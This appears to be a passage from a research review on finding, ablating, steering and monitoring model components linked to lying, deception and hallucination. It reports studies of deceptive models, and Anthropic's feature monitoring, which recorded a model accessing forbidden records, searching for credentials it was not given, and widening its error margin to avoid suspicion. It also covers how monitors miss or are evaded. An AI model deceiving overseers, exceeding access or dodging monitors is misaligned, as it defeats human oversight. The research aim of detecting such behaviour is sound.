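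Even a neuron that signals "this claim is false" could support both correct and incorrect answers. It would help a model correct a user, but it could equally help a model follow instructions to lie, as such a signal may have done in Campbell and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA-2-70b-chat.

Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning may also rely on neurons with ordinary meanings. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden or harmful behaviours, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. A label such as "backdoor neuron" could then correctly describe the neuron's part in the new behaviour but omit its earlier function.

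## Does it work to remove or boost a fixed set of components?

A component that supports both correct and incorrect answers might still be worth removing. If a few attention heads contribute to most of a model's lies, a developer could switch them off permanently and accept some side effects. A developer could instead strengthen heads that carry information about what is true. Neither approach requires retraining the model, and a few hundred examples are often enough to choose the heads. But the change usually applies to every prompt, whether or not the model was about to give a bad answer, so its value also depends on how it affects answers that would have been good anyway.

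### Removing the heads behind instructed lies

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tested removal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads. They asked the model simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, with and without an instruction to lie. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong without the instruction and almost always answered falsely with it.

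They chose the heads greedily. They set the output of the head whose removal reduced lying most to zero, then repeatedly added whichever head reduced lying most when removed along with those already chosen. With 12 heads zeroed, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie about as rarely as it did without that instruction. In an example with a longer reply, the model was told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is. It described a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described the founder of Amazon.

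The model then gave correct answers, so it can evidently recall these facts without the heads. The heads' role is less clear. In other tests, the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply seemed to collect the subject of the question and the instruction to lie in layers 10 to 12, and the last token read the result around layer 13. Removing heads along this route may just stop the model from following the instruction. If so, removing them might also interfere with legitimate requests for untrue text, such as fiction. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking.

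The paper doesn't report how removing the heads affected other tasks, but it does report the side effects of steering the model along a direction that separates lying from honesty in layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, steering it towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent. Steering at the same strength lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, from 61.3 to 59.7 percent. In simulated sales conversations, steering towards honesty made the model more honest but generally worse at selling.

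### Heads chosen in one game and tested in others

Deception that the prompt never asked for is a more serious concern for AI safety. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied it in four open reasoning models and five situations where a model could gain from deception. The models bluffed in a card game, guided someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, recommended investments on commission, sold used cars with hidden defects, and negotiated job offers.

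To find where a model commits to deceiving, they cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they treated the sentence as a commitment to deceive. They then looked for the heads involved:

1. Pair each deceptive sentence with an honest continuation from the same point in the reasoning.
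2. Estimate how much less likely the deceptive sentence would become if a head's output came from the honest continuation instead.
3. On examples from the card game, Bluff, keep the smallest set of top-ranked heads that at least halves the sentence's average probability per token. They tried sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 heads and so on.
4. Freeze that set and test it on new Bluff examples and in the other situations.

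The table shows how much patching lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence. The last three columns are averages over the four other situations, or three of them for Qwen-7B.

| Model | Heads selected | New Bluff examples | Other situations | Random heads | Selected heads, unrelated deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
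| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

The heads chosen in Bluff matter in the other situations too, and far more than random heads do. The last column is a stricter control, in which Merrill and Srivastava filled the same heads with activity from deceptive sentences in unrelated pieces of reasoning. This shouldn't make a model more honest, but it still lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence, because almost any disturbance makes one exact sentence less likely.

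In GPT-OSS-20B, this control had nearly as large an effect as the honest activity. Even pushing the selected heads towards deception lowered the sentence's probability by 51 percent in that model, compared with 1 to 11 percent in the others. Most of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore have little to do with honesty. In the other models, honest activity lowered the probability by 10 to 34 percentage points more than unrelated deception did. This is better evidence that the heads carry something specific.

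This experiment is also not yet a usable safety method. It doesn't remove the heads, and it needs an honest continuation for every case, which a developer could use directly instead.

A steering test on Qwen-7B came closer to practical use. The researchers calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activity in the heads chosen in Bluff, then added it to those heads for the first 50 tokens after the point where the model tended to commit. The deception rate fell in all five situations, from an average of 63.0 to 51.9 percent. They argue that steering for longer could do more, since the model can still decide to deceive after the steering ends. But they used only ten starting points per situation, all with high rates of deception, so the test doesn't show how steering would affect reasoning that was already honest.

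Some of the behaviour may not be deception either. In the maze, any recommendation off the shortest path counted as deceptive, even if it was only a mistake.

### Strengthening truthful heads

The best-known attempt to boost good components is inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

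1. Train a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones.
2. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. In LLaMA-7B, the best probe was 83.3 percent accurate, while many others did no better than chance. The main experiments used 48 heads.
3. For each selected head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
4. Push the head's output along this direction for every token the model writes.

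The push is:

new output = old output + α × σ × direction

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the direction, and α sets the strength. The added term is the same for every prompt, so a developer can build it into the model's parameters with almost no added computation.

On TruthfulQA, the intervention raised the score for answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5 to 65.1 percent in Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 percent in Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. In the original LLaMA-7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6 to 49.1 percent, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Intervening along random directions had almost no effect.

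The strength of the intervention matters because a model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little. When Li, Patel and colleagues increased the strength, LLaMA replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually fell. At a moderate strength, the heads and directions found using TruthfulQA also improved accuracy on three other sets of factual questions, by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. This is some evidence against serious side effects, at least when the user wants a true answer.

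### Do related models share truthful heads?

If truthful heads stay the same when developers adapt a model, developers could identify those heads once and reuse the list. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each head a truth score. The score is the accuracy of a probe that predicts from the head's output whether an answer fits a supplied text or image.

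Truth scores for a base model and for image-reading models built from it had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98 when the probes used similar data. With different data, the correlations between Vicuna-7B and models built from it were 0.51 to 0.64. Vicuna's correlation with Mistral-7B, which has separate origins, was only 0.04 to 0.08. Related models probably have similar scores because adapting a model barely changes the parameters of its attention heads.

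Choi and colleagues then used the scores to boost some heads more than others, multiplying each head's output by:

1 + λ × normalised truth score

In one version, the normalised score is the head's truth score minus the average for its layer. This version strengthens heads above the average and weakens those below it, but switches none off.

The results were uneven. With scores taken from Vicuna, the image model LLaVA-1.5 mentioned objects that weren't in the picture in 17.4 percent of sentences, down from 23.0 percent. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, the same approach changed the accuracy of four models by −0.6 to +2.2 percentage points.

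A larger gain on text seems to come from a change in which verdict the model preferred, rather than a better ability to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones. Vicuna's accuracy at distinguishing the two rose from 38.9 to 48.5 percent after a boost based on scores from its base model, LLaMA2-7B. The reported precision and recall imply that the two kinds of answer were equally common, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. They also imply that Vicuna gave one of the two verdicts about 21 percent of the time before the boost and 70 percent afterwards. The best result on this test, 58.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, was somewhat better than guessing.

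In a retest on Llama-2-7B-chat, with GPT-5.1 grading the answers, inference-time intervention raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA only from 56.4 to 57.6 percent. The gain was much larger in the 2023 experiments, but they used a different model and grader, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. Developers can't assume that the early results will carry over.

Multiplying a head's output could make errors more common. A head with an accurate probe may still promote the wrong answer, as the heads that responded to false claims seemed to do in Qwen3-8B, and multiplying its output would amplify that effect. Adding a chosen direction avoids this risk.

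### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also have less effect than expected because of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define it as:

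self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token, and the researchers replace its output with its output on an unrelated text, which contributes nothing to that token. The head's direct contribution changes by −0.5. If the token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3 logits.

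Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect, possibly 30 percent, needs no backup component. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of that vector's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector usually makes the vector shorter. Dividing by a smaller number then makes what remains larger, including other support for the same token. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote but erase less of it after the removal.

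Attention heads can compensate too. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the name in GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppressing heads suppressed it less, and some other later heads copied it more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a search can easily miss backup heads in this model. The eight known backups barely stood out from the other heads when the researchers removed heads one at a time (AUROC 0.60), but were much easier to identify when they removed the three main heads first (AUROC 0.94).

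A small effect from a single removal doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant. Suppose a wrong answer leads by 1 logit and one head contributes 2 logits to that lead. Removing the head should put the right answer ahead by 1. But if other components restore 1.5 logits, the wrong answer still leads by 0.5, and the head appears not to matter. The greedy search in *Can LLMs Lie?* partly avoids this problem because it tests each new head with the previously selected heads removed. It could still miss two heads that can each produce the same effect alone.

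*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair after a component is removed comes from opposition already present in the intact model, not from other components responding to the damage. In the naming task, all seven heads that fitted this account were sources of such opposition. If other components normally offset part of a head's output, removing the head also removes that offset. Under either explanation, a developer who removes a harmful head should expect a smaller change than its direct contribution suggests.

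### How common must errors be?

Whether an intervention improves accuracy depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose it affects *N* answers, of which a share *e* are wrong. It fixes a fraction *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction *b* of the right ones:

- answers fixed: *f* × *e* × *N*
- answers broken: *b* × (1 − *e*) × *N*

Accuracy rises only if the first number is larger than the second, which means that *fe* > *b*(1 − *e*). Rearranging this gives the break-even rule:

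*e* > *b* / (*f* + *b*)

In the 100-question example, removing the copying head fixes every wrong answer and breaks one-third of the right ones. Removal therefore raises accuracy only if more than (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 25 percent, of the answers were wrong to begin with, and in this example only 10 percent were.

On determinants, steering Llama against "minus" flipped about 35 percent of wrong minuses and broke about 95 percent of right ones. At those rates, steering would fix more signs than it broke only if more than about 73 percent of Llama's minuses were wrong (0.95 / 1.30). Excluding flips where the model already favoured the correct sign before steering raises that threshold to 78 percent. If 5 percent were wrong, steering would fix at most 18 of every 1,000 minuses and break about 900.

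The rule is hard to satisfy when a model is usually right. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, an intervention raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. Even an intervention that fixes every error lowers accuracy if it breaks more than about 5 percent of the right answers.

When the rest of the model can do the task alone, *b* can be low. This is probably why removing GPT-J's false induction heads did little harm on correctly labelled prompts. But both *f* and *b* can change with the kind of prompt, so developers need to measure them on prompts like those the model will receive.

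The rule also weights all answers equally, which is often wrong in safety work. If preventing one bad answer is worth losing *c* good ones, the threshold becomes *b* / (*cf* + *b*). With *c* = 10, it falls to about 21 percent for Llama's minuses.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, steering raised honest answers from 20 to 60 percent, so it fixed at least half of the lies. It also lowered MMLU accuracy, which means it broke at least 2.6 percent of right answers. For a model that lies in 1 of every 100 answers, a rough calculation from these rates suggests that steering would be worthwhile if preventing one lie mattered more than keeping about five right answers. Many developers would accept that for serious lies. But the two rates come from different kinds of questions, and there is no estimate of *b* for removing the 12 heads.

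### Choosing components that behave consistently

A developer could try to reduce *b* by selecting only components that behave similarly across conditions. The best evidence for this approach is the two-run method for conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, which selected heads this way and caused little collateral damage. Running the model twice also contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how much choosing consistent heads helped.

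The copying head in the 100-question example does the same thing on every prompt, so selecting components that act alike across prompts wouldn't necessarily exclude it. To exclude it, a developer would have to require a consistent effect on the correct answer and include false statements in the prompts used for selection. Even then, the method can't exclude a component whose effect reverses only under untested conditions. Merrill and Srivastava's results are encouraging because heads chosen in a single game still had an effect in quite different situations. Selecting only heads that work in several games might improve on this.

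### Intervening only when an error is likely

A fixed set of components doesn't require a permanent change. A developer could apply the intervention only when some trigger suggests that the model is about to make an error, which would leave most of the right answers alone. If the trigger catches a share *t* of wrong answers and wrongly flags a share *p* of right ones, the intervention improves accuracy when:

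*t* × *f* × *e* > *p* × *b* × (1 − *e*)

If 5 percent of Llama's minuses were wrong, the trigger would have to flag wrong minuses at about 52 times the rate of right ones. A trigger that caught 80 percent of the wrong minuses could therefore flag at most about 1.5 percent of the right ones. A more selective intervention could work with a much less accurate trigger.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The nearest test is Merrill and Srivastava's 50-token steering, but they already knew where the model was likely to commit to deception. They separately trained classifiers to recognise these points from the model's attention patterns and activations. In situations left out of training, the classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.76. Merrill and Srivastava suggest using such predictions to revise a sentence before the model continues, but they didn't test prediction and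 steering together.

### Acting on smaller units

Intervening on parts of heads, or on neurons, does not necessarily leave more useful behaviour intact than intervening on whole heads. The 2023 study of inference-time intervention compared whole heads with individual dimensions of their outputs, using the same total number of dimensions for both. Intervening on individual dimensions made 55.3 percent of answers truthful, compared with 45.1 percent for whole heads, but gave a lower combined score for truthful and informative answers (39.2 percent compared with 42.3 percent). It also did much more damage to the model's prediction of ordinary text, raising the average prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.16 to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for whole heads.

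Individual dimensions of a head's output may be poor units to remove or boost, and neurons could work better. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were very task-specific, so removing neurons should do less damage to other tasks. It wouldn't necessarily protect right answers within the same task, because removing a neuron that always promotes "John" would make "John" less likely both when it is right and when it is wrong.

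## Does it work to monitor a fixed set of components?

A monitor reads some of the model's activations without changing the model, and flags an answer for checking when they suggest it is wrong or dishonest. Mistakes do less harm in monitoring than in removing components, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check rather than the loss of a correct answer.

Monitoring a component can reveal errors even if the component doesn't affect the answer, but only if it behaves differently when the model is wrong. Removing a component, however, fixes errors only if it helps cause them.

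### How much an alarm tells us

The value of a signal depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong answers with the signal / share of right answers with the signal

The odds of an error after finding a component active are the original odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how often the component is active in wrong answers divided by how often it is active in right ones. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong, so the original odds are 1 to 19. If a component is active in 90 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones, the ratio is 1, and finding it active leaves the chance of an error at 5 percent.

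A component that supports both right and wrong answers could still be useful for monitoring if its strength differs between them. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong, and the component is strongly active in 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. An answer with strong activity then has a 24 percent chance of being wrong. Most flagged answers would be right, but checking only those, an eighth of the total, would find 60 percent of the errors.

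The answer a component favours can help predict errors even when the component's strength doesn't. The copying head in the 100-question example always adds 2 logits to the stated answer, so its strength is the same whether the model is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), even though the head causes every error. But a monitor could flag prompts where the head favours one answer and the rest of the model favours another. This happens with all 10 wrong answers and 30 of the 90 right ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A flagged answer would have a 25 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent overall.

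### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, built monitors from very small sets of neurons in six open models. They selected the neurons in five steps:

1. Ask the model each trivia question ten times. Keep 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly.
2. Use another model, GPT-4o, to mark the words that state the answer.
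3. Measure the size of each neuron's output relative to the total output of its MLP layer, averaging separately over the answer words and the other words.
4. Train a linear classifier to pick out the answer words of wrong answers, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights, which they call H-neurons.

This measure captures how strongly a neuron contributes but not what it writes. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty partly by switching off the selected neurons and checking how well the model still answered trivia questions. This favours neurons the model doesn't need for correct answers, so the selection can't show how often neurons that predict errors also matter for correct answers.

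The selected neurons made up at most 0.035 percent of a model's total, and in Llama-3.1-8B there were about ten. The table shows how accurately they classified new answers, half of which were right and half wrong. The accuracy of the same number of randomly chosen neurons is in brackets.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
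| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The neurons transferred fairly well from trivia to biomedical questions, but in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. In four of the other models, they did better on those questions than on trivia. We might expect this if the neurons mainly respond to missing information, in which case they would probably miss most associated hallucinations.

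These accuracies would also be less impressive in practice, where wrong answers are usually less common than right ones. If Gemma-3-27B's 83.6 percent accuracy applied equally to right and wrong answers, an alarm would be about five times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one. If 5 percent of answers were wrong, only about one alarm in five would be for a wrong answer.

### What else these neurons do

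Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to answer from a misleading text, to abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and to comply with harmful requests. Smaller factors generally had the opposite effects. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

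The effects did not always change steadily as the factor increased. Gemma-3-4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often at first and then less often. On the misleading texts, the compliance score was also the benchmark's accuracy score, because the benchmark gives credit for following the supplied text. The same neurons therefore support answers that it scores as correct. If they track a tendency to go along with the prompt, an alarm based on them will be weaker evidence of an error on tasks where going along is usually right.

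### The neurons are not unique

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The selected neurons again detected wrong answers. In Gemma, nine neurons separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.81, and eight did so for biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.97. Detection was weaker on questions people had typed into a search engine, where four neurons had an AUROC of 0.63.

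Which particular neurons are selected matters much less. Of the 22 examined in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated (absolute correlation above 0.7) with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one almost arbitrarily and discard the rest. Resampling the training data changed many of the selected neurons, and a different penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons ranked at most a quarter of the original selection near the top.

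This is a greater problem for removing neurons than for monitoring them. A monitor can use any neuron that carries the signal, but removing one neuron may have little effect if its close substitutes remain.

Cavus and colleagues also tested suppression. Zeroing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. In MedGemma, zeroing seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 percent, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4 percent. The selected neurons had a small effect beyond that of random ones, but the significance tests compared suppression with no intervention rather than with random suppression.

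Suppressing "hallucination neurons" made these models slightly less accurate. One explanation is that the neurons also support correct answers. Another is that suppression made the models refuse more often, which lowered their measured accuracy because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. The second explanation would fit the idea that the neurons promote compliance. A test that counted refusals separately from wrong answers could distinguish the two explanations.

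### New questions and new kinds of task

No neuron was selected on all three of Cavus and colleagues' datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets had four selected neurons in common, the trivia and search-engine sets had one, and the biomedical and search-engine sets had none. Still, a classifier trained on one dataset always ranked answers from the others better than chance. The table gives the AUROC in Gemma, with accuracy at the classifier's original threshold in brackets. This accuracy is the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

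| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedical | Tested on search-engine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 (71%) | 0.87 (78%) | 0.72 (65%) |
| Biomedical | 0.63 (50%) | 0.97 (91%) | 0.65 (50%) |
| Search-engine questions | 0.68 (62%) | 0.81 (54%) | 0.70 (68%) |

The classifier trained on biomedical questions ranked answers to the other questions better than chance, but its alarms were no better than guessing. Nearly all answers in the new data probably fell on one side of its threshold. A developer could correct the threshold with some labelled answers from the new domain, but wouldn't discover the problem from the AUROC alone.

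Transfer was much worse across different kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on trivia, legal questions, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgements and code vulnerabilities. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.78 on the domain used for training and 0.56 on the others. Classifiers transferred better between legal and science questions, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions.

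Some scores were well below 0.5. In Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so neurons that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons have opposite roles in different domains. A simpler possibility is that some neurons track the answer "yes". On a yes-or-no task, such a neuron will predict errors if the model answers yes too often, and correct answers if it answers no too often. Some comparisons used as few as 26 answers.

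Vaddi and Vaddi also zeroed the neurons in three of the models. This changed the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so in this test the neurons that predicted errors had almost no causal effect on those errors.

### Reading the question instead of the model

An accurate monitor may only be detecting which questions are difficult. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes information available to any model that reads the question, such as its topic, from information private to the model that answers it, such as whether it recalled the fact. Researchers can separate the two by training a probe on one model's activations to predict whether a different model will answer correctly.

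Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison earlier, in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. They used a probe on Llama 2 7B's activations at the end of the question, before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would hallucinate. Average accuracy across 15 kinds of task was 84 percent. For question answering, accuracy was 82.6 percent with Llama's own activations and 81.0 percent when Llama's hallucinations were predicted from Mistral-7B's activations. Mistral's activations can't contain any record of Llama's attempt to recall the answer, so most of the information needed for the prediction was available from the question.

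A monitor that detects difficult questions can still be useful, but it will miss unexpected errors on easy ones. It may also become outdated when further training teaches the model to answer questions that used to be difficult. Like the neuron classifiers, the probe transferred poorly between tasks. When Ji and colleagues trained it on translation, it was 37.5 percent accurate on question answering.

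### When the right answer is readable but unspoken

A different kind of monitor would compare the model's answer with the information encoded in the model and treat a mismatch as a sign of deception, but ordinary errors can produce the same mismatch.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual errors in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the right answer as readable if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than those of up to eight other answers of the same kind. They tried three ways of reading the residual stream:

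- Decoding it as if it were the final layer found the right answer in 23 to 42 percent of errors, depending on the model.
- Correcting for the difference between the middle and final layers first gave 33 to 43 percent.
- A trained probe gave 27 to 31 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a control probe trained on random labels.

The three methods often disagreed about which errors were readable, and only 10 to 16 percent of errors were readable by all of them. A monitor's list of answers the model "knew" would therefore depend heavily on which method it used. Ruscio and Thompson caution against treating readability as a belief.

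A model may also answer incorrectly without anything suppressing the correct answer. For some facts, a model succeeded with one prompt format and failed with another. Copying the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the layers, corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with at most 12 percent when the residual stream came from a different question. The failing run seems to have carried too little support for the correct answer.

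*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme gap. In some cases, a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. As in Ruscio and Thompson's tests, the researchers had the correct answer and could check how the model scored it. A monitor in use usually wouldn't have the correct answer and would have to work out which of many partly supported answers was right.

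Some knowledge may seem hidden inside a model only because the threshold for choosing an answer is badly placed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. Shifting its output scores by a single fixed amount raised its accuracy to 81 percent. The information had reached the output, but a constant bias toward one verdict obscured it. Researchers should compare a monitor with the model's own output scores, corrected in the same way, before concluding that the monitor detects hidden knowledge.

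### Internal features in safety audits

Developers already use internal features to look for misbehaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic reported using sparse-autoencoder features and other interpretability methods to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes its first use of feature monitoring on a large scale during training:

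1. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.
2. Regularly sample transcripts from training and flag those in which a feature's peak activity reaches the top 1 percent of a reference set.
3. Group the flagged transcripts with the help of Claude, and discard groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason.
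4. Have people review the most worrying groups.

The third step is necessary because a deception feature can be active when the model merely reads about deception or writes a dishonest character. The threshold also produces many false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts contained misbehaviour, and a feature flagged all of these and 1 percent of the rest, only about 9 percent of the flagged transcripts would contain misbehaviour. Anthropic gives examples of what the monitoring found, but not rates of false alarms and missed cases.

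One example shows a useful difference in which features were active. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. When the model then widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

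### What the feature labels mean

Anthropic supported the labels with the contrasting texts, the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and the words each feature makes more likely. It also tested some features by steering, which showed that a feature's effect on behaviour can be uncertain even when its label is accurate.

In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" led the model to look for ordinary ways to do the task. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour, but greater strengthening reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness. High activity could therefore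 precede either misbehaviour or a refusal.

Features with reassuring labels can also be warning signs, and a monitor limited to alarming concepts would miss them. Directions for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. Steering along these directions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often.

Two methods for detecting the same thing may also disagree. Anthropic used a probe and a model trained to describe activations in words to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the descriptions. The descriptions produced few false alarms on real coding work, indicating such awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, but Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

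### Testing a monitor

A sound test would fix the components and the alarm threshold in advance, then report results separately for each type of error. Guesses about unfamiliar people, confident false associations, arithmetic mistakes, agreement with a mistaken user and deliberate lies may affect the components differently. An average would mostly reflect the most common type in the test.

The test should include new kinds of task as well as new questions, and errors should occur at a realistic rate. It should also compare the monitor with random neurons, corrected output scores and a probe on another model's activations. If that probe works equally well, the monitor probably isn't detecting anything specific to the model being monitored.

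Developers would need to repeat all of this after further training. Gao and colleagues found that classifiers built on chat models still ranked answers better than chance in those models' base versions, so the signal can persist through a large change in training. But they didn't reuse the original thresholds, because training shifts neurons' overall activity. The behaviour can also change while the signal stays. Pandey's training reduced agreement with false beliefs but left truth probes about as accurate. In Claude Mythos Preview, the effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a feature that once preceded misbehaviour might come to precede refusals.

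Training a model to avoid setting off its monitor would add another risk, because the model could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that its feature monitoring revealed, but didn't use the features' activity directly as a training signal.
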